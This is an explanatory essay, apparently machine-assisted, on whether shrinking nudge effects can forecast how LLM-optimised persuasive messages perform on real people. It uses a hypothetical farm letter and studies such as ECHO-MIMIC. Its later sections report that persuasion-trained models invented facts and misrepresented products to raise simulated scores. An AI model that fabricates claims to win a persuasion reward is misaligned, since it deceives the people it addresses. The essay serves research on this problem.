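# Do shrinking nudge effects predict how well AI-optimised persuasive messages work on people?

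## The question and the measures it needs

Governments, firms and charities send messages to try to persuade people to do things such as pay a tax bill on time or book a vaccination. Behavioural scientists have tested such messages in hundreds of studies, and the effects published in their journals are mostly much larger than those government teams find when they send comparable messages to far more people. Researchers now also use language models, the software behind chatbots, to write the messages and to simulate the people who receive them. A message can be rewritten many times this way before a person reads it.

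Suppose an agricultural office wants farmers to leave the margins of their fields to wild plants. Dsouza, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring Collective Action with LLM-Guided Evolution*, built a system for roughly this task, in which one model rewrites messages and another responds to them as a farmer. They used no human participants and call for field studies before any deployment. Suppose the office has a letter from a similar system, and that the letter raised sign-up among simulated farmers from 20 to 30 percent. The office is about to post it to 10,000 real farmers and must tell the budget department how many extra sign-ups to expect. At face value, the answer is 1,000. Few people who know the history of such letters would give that estimate, but it is much less clear what the estimate should be.

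### Nudges, arguments and subsidies

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. The word comes from a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) quote the book's definition of a nudge as something that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Examples include reminders, warnings and default rules, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan that people can leave.

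Nudges are fairly easy to distinguish from financial incentives. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) writes that a "subsidy is not a nudge", and neither is a tax or a fine. Nudges are harder to distinguish from arguments. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) describes a surgeon who can tell a patient either that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years after an operation, or that one in five still suffer from it. The patient hears about the feeding tube and the painful recovery either way, but a surgeon who picks the first wording is nudging. In Parmer's other example, a cafeteria designer who puts well-lit fruit at the entrance is nudging, whereas placards making the case for fruit would be an attempt to persuade. For Parmer, then, a nudge does something other than straightforwardly supply relevant information.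 Sunstein uses a broader definition that includes calorie labels, and he holds that some nudges work precisely because they inform people.

Forecasting the uptake of a letter doesn't require settling this dispute, but the kind of letter matters. The best behavioural messages that Dsouza and colleagues obtained rely on social proof (the neighbours are doing it) and low-risk trials, while the best economic ones offer subsidies or premiums. DellaVigna and Linos excluded experiments with financial incentives from their comparison of journal and government results. Any discount their figures imply is therefore not based on letters that offer money, and an office whose winning letter promises a payment per hectare would need other evidence.

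### What a trial measures

In a randomised trial the office would draw lots. A thousand farmers get the new letter and a thousand do not, and since only chance separates the groups, a difference in sign-up beyond what chance would produce is the letter's doing. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, write the quantity such a trial is after, the average treatment effect, as

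average treatment effect = E[μ_T(Π) − μ_C(Π)]

Here Π is a person's profile, μ_T(Π) is the average outcome for people with that profile who receive the treatment, μ_C(Π) is the average for people with the same profile who do not, and E is the average over the whole population. Each farmer either gets the letter or does not, so nobody can observe this number directly, but a trial can estimate it.

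Suppose 230 of the 1,000 farmers with the letter sign up, and 200 of the 1,000 without it. The percentage-point effect is the share who act in the treated group minus the share who act in the control group, which here is 23 − 20 = 3 points. The relative effect divides that difference by the control share, giving 3/20, or 15 percent. For outcomes measured as amounts, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. If farmers with the letter set aside 1.2 hectares on average, farmers without it set aside 1.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.2.

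A gap of 3 points in a trial of this size is weak evidence, because a letter with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Publication bias, the greater chance that a study is published when its result is positive or statistically significant, can inflate estimates by selecting such chance results. If twenty teams test a letter whose true effect is 1 point, and only the two with the largest results publish, at 4 and 5 points, the average published effect will be 4.5 points. DellaVigna and Linos use the term for all stages of selection, including studies that researchers never write up.

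Heterogeneity means real differences in effect between studies, beyond sampling error. For example, the letter may add 1 point in a dairy district and 5 points in an arable one, and studying more farmers would not remove that difference.

All of this also applies to simulations. A simulated audience is a set of prompts that each have a language model answer or act in place of a person. Each prompt contains a persona, which describes the person the model should play. In Hut and Masoero's example, the persona is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics, and the model predicts whether this shopper clicks on a banner on a shop's website. The old banner offers free shipping on orders of $25 or more, and the new one advertises 20 percent savings for members today. If 200 of 1,000 such personas click on the old banner and 300 click on the new one, the simulated effect is 10 percentage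 points. Whether the new banner is a nudge depends on whether members get the discount anyway. A simulation can also have the same persona respond to each banner as if it were the first, which no trial can do with a person.

The addition is a second source of error. Hut and Masoero split the total error of a simulated trial in two:

simulated estimate − true effect = (simulator's average over everyone − true effect) + (simulated estimate − simulator's average over everyone)

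They call the first bracket approximation error and the second subsampling error. Running more personas reduces subsampling error but not approximation error, so a simulation with a million farmers can still produce a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error. A trial on people has no counterpart to approximation error if it draws its participants from the farmers who will later get the letter and measures the outcome the office cares about.

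### Two ratios

The replication ratio is the effect found in a later or larger test divided by the effect first reported. If a reminder raised sign-up by 8 points in a pilot and by 2 points across the country, its replication ratio is 0.25. The human-to-simulated ratio is the effect on people divided by the effect on a simulated audience, for the same message and the same outcome. If a letter has an effect of 10 points in simulation and 2 points when mailed to people, that ratio is 0.2.

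The simulated and real effects have to be measured on exactly the same outcome. If simulated farmers say whether they would sign up but real farmers have to return a form, the ratio mixes the model's error with the usual gap between what people intend and what they do.

The question is whether the replication ratios of nudges forecast the human-to-simulated ratios of optimised messages (texts that someone has chosen or rewritten repeatedly to raise a measured score). The weaker claim is that the two ratios are about equal on average. If so, a forecaster could multiply the simulated gain by the average nudge ratio and be roughly right over many letters. The stronger claim is that the ratios move together, so that the kinds of message that shrink most between a first study and a later one also shrink most between simulation and field. That would help with forecasting a particular letter, but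 it would take far more evidence to establish.

There is reason to doubt that one ratio predicts the other, because their denominators are so different. Both ratios have an effect on people as the numerator. The replication ratio divides it by another measurement on people, which luck and selection may have inflated, while the human-to-simulated ratio divides it by a model's output, which may be wrong in other ways. The two ratios could still agree, but that would need an explanation.

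A forecaster who trusts the shortcut still has to decide whether to discount the effect in percentage points or the relative effect. In the journal articles that DellaVigna and Linos compiled, the average nudge added 8.7 points to a control take-up of 26.0 percent, a relative effect of 33.5 percent. In the government trials, it added 1.4 points to 17.2 percent, a relative effect of 8.1 percent. The ratio of the government effect to the journal effect is about 0.16 in points (1.4/8.7) and about 0.24 in relative terms (8.1/33.5). The ratios differ because the government trials had lower control take-up, so the same number of points is a larger relative gain. The final version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, gives relative effects of 33.4 and 8.0 percent. Both ratios stay the same to two decimal places.

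The choice between absolute and relative effects changes the agricultural office's estimate. Multiplying the simulated 10-point increase by 0.16 gives 1.6 points, or 160 extra farmers out of 10,000. In relative terms, the simulated rise from 20 to 30 percent is a 50 percent increase, and multiplying that by 0.24 gives 12 percent. That means 240 extra farmers if 20 percent of real farmers would have signed up anyway, but only 60 if 5 percent would have. The office therefore needs a real control rate to use the relative effect. The simulation is a poor source for that rate, since the uncorrected simulator in Hut and Masoero's study overestimated its users' baseline activity.

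Cohen's d can mislead when simulated answers vary less than human ones, because it divides the effect by the standard deviation of the answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that several comparisons have found less variance in language models' answers than in people's. Suppose the letter leads both simulated and real farmers to add 0.2 hectares on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 hectares for simulated farmers and 1.0 for real ones. The simulated d is then 0.4 and the human d is 0.2, so the human-to-simulated ratio is one half even though the effect in hectares is the same.

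The ratio of two average effects can differ from the average of the individual ratios. Suppose one letter has an effect of 10 points in simulation and 2 on people, and another has an effect of 1 point in both. The average human effect divided by the average simulated effect is 3/11, or 0.27, but the average of the two letters' ratios is 0.6. The 0.16 above is a ratio of averages, and those averages cover different nudges because the government trials did not exactly repeat the published ones. It is a fair summary of the two bodies of work, but only a proxy for the replication ratio of any single message.

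### Direction, ranking and size

A simulation can predict whether a letter helps or harms, which of several letters works best, and how large an effect each one has. It can easily get some of these right and others wrong. The invented figures below show the effects, in percentage points, of three letters on people and on two simulated audiences.

| Letter | People | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|---|
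| Plain reminder | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Comparison with neighbours | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Offer of a one-season trial | 3 | 21 | 2 |

Both audiences predict the direction of every effect correctly. Audience A also ranks the letters correctly but makes their effects about seven times too large. Audience B gets the average size exactly right but the ranking wrong, so an office that relied on it would post the plain reminder, the weakest of the three. Dividing A's figures by seven brings all of them close to the truth, and a trial of one letter on real farmers would have been enough to find a usable divisor. This is a simple form of calibration, which means correcting simulated results with human data so that their size matches what people do. A single divisor can't fix B because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A discount borrowed from nudges is also a single divisor, so it can correct only the size of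 the effects and assumes that the ranking is already right.

Researchers who test simulations sometimes differ in which of the three they measure. Hullman and colleagues separate studies that check the direction and statistical significance of effects from studies that check their correlation and size. They also describe a more modest use of simulation, in which researchers look only for an indication of direction and for the most promising of many designs, which they then test on people. This approach can still work when the simulated effects are seven times too large.

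A high score on one measure is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and actual effects across 70 survey experiments. A correlation stays the same if every simulated effect is ten times larger, and Hullman and colleagues report that the simulated effects in that work did exceed the human ones. The correlation also covers 476 effects from experiments on different subjects, where strong treatments have much larger effects than weak ones. Twenty versions of the same letter may differ by fractions of a point, so the 0.85 doesn't show how well simulations can choose between them.

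Direction is the least demanding of the three measures, and it can make a poor simulator look good. Hut and Masoero compared simulated with recorded results for 67 marketing tests, and the signs agreed in 70 percent of them. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 57 percent. A second run of the same real experiments would have agreed with the first only about 69 percent of the time, because many of the true effects were close to zero. The simulator also tended to predict positive effects, which raises agreement on a mostly positive set even if the simulator can't distinguish one test from another. Its errors in effect size were several times as large as the typical recorded effect.

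The answer also matters for assessing misuse. A fraudster or a covert political campaign can test thousands of messages on a simulated audience for very little money, and people assessing the danger will often know only the simulated gain. If a message reaches a million people, a simulated gain of 10 points implies that it persuades 100,000 of them. If the true human-to-simulated ratio is 0.2, it persuades 20,000, and an assessor who relies on the simulated figure overstates the harm fivefold. An assessor who applies a ratio of 0.05, because nudges have so often had smaller effects than expected, predicts 5,000 and understates the harm by three quarters.

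## How messages are optimised on simulated farmers

The agricultural office's letter is invented, but existing systems such as Dsouza and colleagues' ECHO-MIMIC could write one. ECHO searches for rules that tell a farmer what to do with each plot of land, and MIMIC searches for messages that lead a simulated farmer to adopt those rules. Simulated audiences are attractive mainly because they are fast. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) explain in *TextBO*, a paper on optimising advertising images, that models now produce new advertisements in minutes, while testing them on people typically takes days to weeks.

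### From a farm's profit to a landscape plan

Dsouza and colleagues created a test landscape of five synthetic farms by dividing an area around random points. They then split each farm into nine plots, each with a 60 percent chance of being cropland and a 40 percent chance of being habitat such as grassland or broadleaf wood. The crops and yields follow the distributions in Canada's 2022 crop inventory, so the mix of wheat and oats is realistic. On each plot a farmer can set aside some of the field margin, convert some of the area to habitat, or do neither.

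Stage 1 uses an existing model of farm ecology and economics to compute how much margin to set aside and how much land to convert on every plot. It chooses the amounts that give the highest net present value, which is future income minus costs, with later years given less weight.

In stage 2, a language model writes short Python programs that read a plot's crops, yields and prices and output those two numbers. The system runs each program and measures how far its output is from the stage 1 answer. It keeps programs with small errors, and the model rewrites them. This repeats for up to 25 generations, with 25 programs in each. If a program crashes, the system calls a model again to try to repair it. The best programs reached an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.95. From then on, each farm's program represents the farmer's habits.

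Stage 3 runs the same kind of search, but its goal is to connect habitat. Wild species need connected patches of habitat, so the best use of one plot depends on what lies next to it, and the most profitable choice for each farm can leave the landscape fragmented. The system computes the plan that scores highest on a connectivity index, then evolves programs to reproduce that plan using only what a single farmer can observe. This proved much harder, and accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.35.

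### How the messages evolve

In Stage 4, a writing model drafts a letter, and a farmer model receives it together with a persona. The farmer model can edit its program so that the farm sets aside more margin or converts more land, or it can refuse. The system then runs the program, compares the result with the landscape plan, and keeps letters that bring the farm closer to the plan.

Each simulated farmer has one of three personas. The resistant farmer distrusts new methods and values traditional practice, the economic farmer wants profit and a good return on investment, and the social farmer pays attention to neighbours and community norms. The writing model's instructions depend on the type of message. For a behavioural message, it should use devices such as social proof, commitment and framing, without significant new financial incentives. For an economic message, it designs a package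 of payments within a budget.

New drafts come from five operations, each of which is a prompt to a language model:

- Mutation makes a small change to one message.
- Crossover combines two messages.
- Divergence takes two messages and asks for one as different from them as possible.
- Convergence finds the ideas that two messages share and builds something new on them.
- Reflection shows the model the best few messages with their scores and asks for a better one.

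Suppose one draft includes the claim that three neighbours have already set aside their margins, and another includes a suggestion to try it on one field for one season. Crossover would produce a letter with both. If that letter scores well, mutation might then replace "three neighbours" with "most farms on your road". Neither operation ensures that the new phrase is true, so an office would have to check it.

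The message search kept 25 draft letters at a time and ran for at most ten generations. If each generation brought 25 new letters, the system scored up to about 250 to choose one. Some of the winning letter's lead will be luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Here the luck comes from chance variation in a model's responses, rather than from the sampling of farmers as it would in a trial.

### What an accuracy of 0.82 means

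In the farm test, the messages' average accuracy ranged from 0.71 with GPT-5 nano to 0.82 with GPT-5 mini. Each average covers five farms and two seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). Dsouza and colleagues gave the same task to two general-purpose tools: DSPy MIPROv2, which tunes prompts automatically, and AutoGen, a framework for making several models work together. Those tools reached 0.33 to 0.46.

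It would be easy to read 0.82 as the share of farmers who said yes, but it measures something else. For each farm, the error is

error = average over plots of ( |planned margin − actual margin| + |planned habitat − actual habitat| )

and accuracy is one minus the error. The planned margin is the number of directions in which the plan calls for a margin, divided by four, so a plan with margins in two directions has a target of one half. Accuracy is therefore the closeness of the farm's final state to a target. A treatment effect is the difference that a message makes, and the two can come apart completely. The invented figures below are for a plot where the plan calls for half the margin and no new habitat, and where none of the farmers converts any land.

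| Farmer | Margin before the letter | Margin after the letter | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | none | 0.90 |
| B | none | 40% | +40 points | 0.90 |
| C | none | 100% | +100 points | 0.50 |
| D | none | none | none | 0.50 |

A's and B's letters both score 0.90, although A's had no effect and B's worked well. C's letter had the largest effect, but it overshot the plan, so it scores no better than the letter D threw away.

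Applying the discount from nudges to accuracy scores makes no sense. The ratio of 0.16 between government and journal effects would turn an accuracy of 0.82 into 0.13. On the plot in the table, a farmer who converts no land can't score below 0.50, whatever happens to the margin. To reach 0.13, the farmer would have to convert more than a third of the plot to habitat that the plan doesn't call for, so the discounted letter would have a bigger effect on the land than the original.

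The difference between 0.82 for MIMIC and 0.46 for AutoGen, both with GPT-5 mini, compares two ways of writing a message. It doesn't measure the effect of receiving a message, because neither score comes from simulated farmers who received nothing. The paper's second test shows how much scores depend on the task. In that test, five simulated electric car owners chose when to charge, and MIMIC scored 0.91 to 0.94. The rival tools scored 0.70 to 0.83, about the same as MIMIC did with the farmers. The car owners may be easier to persuade, or they may have started closer to the target.

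Another gap in the farm score is that it depends on how many directions the margins cover but not on which ones. A farmer who puts margins to the north and south when the plan calls for east and west gets full marks, even if the margins connect to nothing. A message with a perfect score could therefore still fail to produce the connected habitat that was the purpose of the exercise. Stage 3 did score the directions themselves, which may partly explain why its accuracies were so much lower.

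The simulation could produce an effect size if someone also ran the same farmer models with a letter on an unrelated subject, then subtracted the amount of margin they set aside after that letter from the amount they set aside after the real one. The unrelated letter is needed because a model that has just received a message and a chance to edit its program may make edits whatever the message says. The result would be a difference in land, so comparing it with the office's rise in sign-ups from 20 to 30 percent would also require a rule for what counts as signing up.

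### The same model as writer and farmer

Dsouza and colleagues list the same five models for writing messages, rewriting them and simulating farmers, and report each message score under a single model's name. As far as the paper shows, messages written by GPT-5 mini, for example, were shown to farmers simulated by the same model.

A writer model and a reader model with the same training may share habits that no real farmer has. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) suggest that their simulated shoppers may favour some texts simply because the style matches the shoppers' own. Using a different model as the reader is a partial check. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model to persuade another model and found that its improvement carried over to other kinds of receiver, so shared style can't explain all such gains. But chat models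 from different companies also have much in common, including a tendency to go along with what they are told.

Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, expect persuasion to often be less effective on people for this reason. In their simulations, one agent urges another to eat less meat, and the recipient is either a young, progressive city-dweller or an older, conservative man from the countryside. The conservative recipient's stated intention to eat less meat fell in the early rounds, but after about three rounds the average intention was rising for both recipients, with every model the researchers tried. They have not yet tested the arguments on people, so nobody knows whether real conservatives would respond the same way.

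ECHO-MIMIC may be especially open to this problem. Its score rewards exact amounts, so the two models score well when the writing model states the amounts plainly and the farmer model carries them out. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so a high score could show only that the farmer model understood a request, not that it was persuaded. The farmer model is allowed to refuse, but this helps only if it refuses about as often as a real farmer would.

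Dsouza and colleagues found that behavioural messages worked best on farmers with a social persona, and economic messages on those with an economic one. But the prompt had already described the social farmer as someone influenced by neighbours, so finding that a message about neighbours works is close to restating the prompt. It doesn't show how many real farmers are like that, or how strongly they respond. Economic farmers also came to respond to behavioural messages after some generations, which is a little more informative because the persona doesn't imply it.

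Personas may not be the best way to imitate a decision-maker. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) covers 446 court sessions with 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The researchers described each judge in the prompt by the parameters of a mathematical model of belief. The simulated verdicts matched the real ones better than verdicts from persona descriptions did. Part of the advantage may arise because the researchers fitted the parameters to the judge's own verdicts. An agricultural office could copy the method only if it had records of its farmers' past decisions.

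Dsouza and colleagues write that personas and simulated code edits are "proxies that require validation with real participants". In their plan for field use, each real mailing would count as a new generation in the search, and some farmers would be held back at random to form the control group that the simulated test lacks.

### Which of the winning messages are nudges

Dsouza and colleagues use "nudge" for both kinds of message, but the best economic ones offer subsidies or premiums, so we can't use the results of nudge trials to predict how well those messages work. Economists' estimates of how farmers respond to payments would be a better starting point.

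Some of the winning behavioural messages may also change farmers' options or prices. A sentence about what the neighbours do changes neither, but offering a low-risk trial could. If farmers could always set aside one margin for one season and then stop, the letter only draws attention to that option. But if the office now promises to release farmers from a five-year contract after the first season, or to pay for ploughing the strip back in, it has changed the offer. The writing model's instructions forbid only "significant" new incentives, so small ones are allowed.

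The farm score does not include cost, which is addressed only by an instruction to stay within a budget. A message that achieves the planned margins by offering $500 per hectare therefore scores the same as one that achieves them by mentioning the neighbours. An office would care a great deal about that difference. It would also have to decide whether it could keep the promise, since the simulated farmer responds to the offer without any payment being made.

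### Other texts optimised on simulated audiences

El and Zou's work stands out because they tested some of their optimised texts on people. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 personas, chose between them. Training favoured the pitch that most personas preferred. In one version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments. The two sample personas in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

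Simulated shoppers chose pitches from a Llama model trained with text feedback over the untrained model's 55.9 percent of the time, 5.9 points above an even split. El and Zou then showed paid participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. That gain of 6.2 points is about 1.05 times the simulated gain, so this evidence gives no reason to discount the simulated gain when predicting the effect on people.

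Treating the 925 choices as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 9.4 points for the human gain, and a ratio of 0.5 to 1.6. But each person made about two dozen choices and each product received up to 19, so the choices aren't independent and the true interval is probably wider. The human test also covers only one of the main experiment's twelve comparisons between trained and untrained models.

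The outcome measured is a bigger obstacle for the agricultural office. Participants saw both pitches side by side and stated a preference, but nobody bought anything. A farmer gets one letter and can ignore it. If 56 percent of people prefer the new letter when they see both, the share who sign up could rise by several points or by none. El and Zou have shown that a simulated preference can match a human preference of the same kind, which counts in favour of simulation, but they haven't compared a simulated choice with an actual purchase.

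Their simulated gains also depend heavily on how they describe the audience. When they replaced the biographies with short demographic profiles in both training and testing, Qwen's gain in the sales task with text feedback rose from 0.5 points to 7.75, and Llama's rose from 5.9 to 7.1. A forecaster who divides a human effect by a simulated one needs to know which of these figures to use as the denominator.

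Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, moved a simulated audience much further. They used historical trials from the Old Bailey, with one model as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence, and the juror reported a probability of convicting after each turn. The training reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror that started at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so both came close to the maximum.

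No people took part, and the trained prosecutors' methods suggest that people would have changed their beliefs much less. The number of invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six, and arguments containing them tended to go with larger shifts in the simulated juror's belief. The prosecutors also used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which makes some sense as a request to a model that reports its belief as a number but would seem odd to a human juror.

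Fabrication makes a forecast harder even for an honest sender. El and Zou also found more misrepresentation after training, though on a far smaller scale. With text feedback, it rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of the Llama model's sales pitches. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. An agricultural office would presumably remove such claims before printing. The letter it posts would then differ from the one that was scored, so the office should run the corrected version through the simulation again before making a forecast.

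Some studies involve people without trying to persuade them. Cheng and You recruited 45 participants to read 149 simulated exchanges and judge the receiver's decisions, and report that the receiver's changes of belief were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This suggests that the simulated reactions look plausible to an observer, but the participants' own opinions were not the outcome, so the study gives no human effect to compare with the simulated one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), includes only studies that report a human outcome, such as a change of opinion or compliance with a request, which would exclude both ECHO-MIMIC and the simulated juror.

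A company choosing only among a few existing texts faces a milder version of the same problem. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a music and wellbeing service that compared three opening messages on 1,000 simulated young users. In simulations with GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5, a message that began by asking how the user was doing did better than one that began with the science. On a seven-point scale, it raised users' intention to begin by 0.27 points more with GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.15 more with Opus 5. When the researchers removed the personas from the GPT-5.6-Sol simulation, the gain in intention rose to 0.35, while the gain in trust fell from 0.25 to 0.04. The same message did better in every simulation, but a forecaster who applied the same discount to each result would get estimates of intention that differ by a factor of more than two, and would still not know how many users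 begin.

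## Why a selected effect shrinks when it is tested again

An effect can shrink between measurements for several unrelated reasons, and these act very differently on nudges published in journals and on messages optimised on a simulated audience. A forecaster who multiplies a simulated gain by a discount taken from nudges assumes that the same causes shrink both effects to a similar degree.

| Cause of shrinkage | Published nudges | Simulated gains |
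|---|---|---|
| Journals favour significant results | Strong when trials are small | Weak, because more personas remove the noise |
| The top score among many candidates is partly luck | Present when a study promotes its best message | Present, but a second run removes it |
| The simulator misjudges some messages | Absent | Present whenever a simulator does the choosing |
| A long search finds messages unlike ordinary ones | Rare | Likely |
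| The outcome, attention or setting changes | Common | Almost always present |

### The publication filter

Suppose many teams each test the same letter, with about 830 farmers per group, in a region where 20 percent of farmers would sign up anyway. The letter truly adds 2 points. A trial of that size has a standard error of about 2 points, meaning that estimates from repeated trials scatter around the true effect with a standard deviation of 2. If journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, a common threshold for statistical significance, readers see only results above 3.92 points. About 17 percent of the trials get that far, and their average is

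average published effect = 2 + 2 × φ(0.96) / [1 − Φ(0.96)] = 2 + 2 × 1.49 ≈ 5 points

Here 0.96 is the distance from the true effect to the threshold, in standard errors. φ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of it. If journals report exact repeats whatever the result, those repeats will average 2 points, so the replication ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. The estimate shrinks even though nobody has made a mistake and the letter works equally well both times.

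*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the exaggeration depends only on the true effect divided by the standard error, and that it falls as that number rises. With four times as many farmers, the standard error is 1 point, the published average is 2.8 and the replication ratio is 0.72. With sixteen times as many, nearly every trial is significant and the ratio is 0.99. Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. In the original example, only about 85 percent of the published 95 percent intervals contain the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator prove that this percentage is below 95 whenever a trial has less than an even chance of reaching significance.

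That chance is called power, and it is often low. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a randomised trial of median power that reaches significance is expected to overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9, which corresponds to a replication ratio of about one third.

The filter also makes effective and useless letters look alike. Trials that cleared the threshold would average 4.7 points for a letter with no effect, compared with 5 for the letter that truly adds 2. Far fewer trials of the useless letter would clear it (2.5 percent against 17), but journal readers can't see those percentages. So no single discount is right even for this one cause, because the correct ratio of true to published effect is 0.4 for the letter that works and zero for the useless one.

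Other causes besides the significance filter probably contributed to the ratio of 0.16 between government and journal results. If every trial had the same true effect and standard error, the filter alone would produce that ratio only if the true effect were about 0.4 standard errors, and trials that weak reach significance only about 6 percent of the time.

Developers of optimised messages can also report only their successes, but this exaggerates an effect only if its estimate is noisy, and a simulation can have almost no noise. With 100,000 personas per group, the standard error in the example falls to about 0.2 points. A more serious problem is that a developer can try several models or descriptions of the audience, which made a large difference in El and Zou's work, and report only the largest gain. A reader who sees only that figure cannot correct for the selection, however many personas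 the developer used.

### Luck among many candidates

Selection also happens within a study. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option picked for having the highest estimate will, on average, fall short of it by 0.85.

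Real candidates usually do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. The shrinkage factor gives that part:

shrinkage factor = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

expected true effect = candidates' average + factor × (measured effect − candidates' average)

Suppose the office tests 25 letters on real farmers, with a control group so large that its noise is negligible. The true effects average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 2, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The highest of 25 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.97, according to the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the winning letter's measured effect should be about 1 + 1.97 × 2.24 = 5.4 points. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the letter's expected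 true effect is 1 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 1.9 points, and the replication ratio is 0.35. If the standard error were half a point, the shrinkage factor would be 0.8, the winner's measured effect would be about 3.2 points, its expected true effect would be 2.8, and the ratio would be 0.86.

The factor shrinks the winner's estimated effect towards the average effect of the letters, which may be well above zero. Multiplying 5.4 by 0.2 would give 1.1 points, which is too low. The two calculations agree when true effects average zero, as Van Zwet and Cator assume. A flat discount always shrinks the estimate towards zero, so it will be too large for a set of letters that mostly work.

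How to correct for the winner's curse depends on what the office wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities. Suppose the best letter truly adds 3 points, but a letter that truly adds 2 gets the highest measured effect, at 5. That estimate is 3 points too high for the letter the office will post and 2 points too high for the best letter. The 1-point difference is the regret, or what the office loses by posting the wrong letter. The budget department needs the 3-point correction, which applies to the letter that goes out.

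In their simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts when the options differed little. This method chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its effect on another. But the uncorrected averages were best for choosing the winner, because they use all the data. Versions of the same letter usually differ little, so the office could sensibly use the uncorrected averages to choose a version and cross-fitting to forecast its effect.

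Calculating the shrinkage factor also requires an estimate of how much true effects vary. Companies that run thousands of online experiments can estimate this from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that uses such records and adds a separate factor for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the overall spread. An agricultural office with records of only five or six letters could not estimate the spread well.

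When the farmers are simulated, the developer can easily remove this kind of luck by scoring the winning letter again with fresh responses from the model. The second score won't include the luck that made the letter win. Removing the same luck from a nudge's measured effect takes a new trial on people.

### Choosing with a simulator that makes mistakes

A second run of the simulator repeats its consistent mistakes. For example, the website Upworthy tested headlines on its visitors from 2013 to 2015, and in 417 of those tests only one of the two most-shown headlines asked a question. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that questions reduced the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. But when Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked a model with 8 billion parameters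 which headline it would click, it favoured questions. An editor who used that model to choose headlines would tend to lose readers.

For a general estimate of what a fallible simulator can achieve, we can borrow a formula from plant and animal breeding. Breeders can't observe an animal's genetic merit directly, so they select on an index of measurable traits. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, give the expected improvement as the intensity of selection, times the standard deviation of true merit, times the correlation between merit and index. For an office that posts only the top-scoring letter, this becomes

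expected human gain over the average candidate = ρ × σ × m(k)

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. In simulation, the best of k letters scores on average m(k) standard deviations above the mean. If a letter scores z standard deviations above the mean in simulation, its expected effect on people is only ρ × z standard deviations above the mean.

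The table below gives the gain in percentage points when true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlations of 0.33 and 0.61 come from comparisons of simulated and human answers to the same experiments.

| Correlation | Best of 5 letters | Best of 25 letters | Best of 250 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 1.72 |
| 1 (perfect simulator) | 1.16 | 1.97 | 2.82 |

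Improving the simulator helps more than lengthening the search. Going from 25 letters to 250 with the weaker simulator adds 0.28 points, whereas switching to the stronger simulator and keeping 25 letters adds 0.55.

The formula assumes that simulated and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, and that the candidates are independent draws from one pool of messages. It also assumes that the correlation holds within that pool. Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 can't establish this, because it was measured across unrelated experiments. Twenty-five rewrites of one letter aren't independent, and their true effects may vary by much less than a point. If the spread of true effects were half as large, every figure in the table would be halved too.

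### Why more simulated farmers don't help for long

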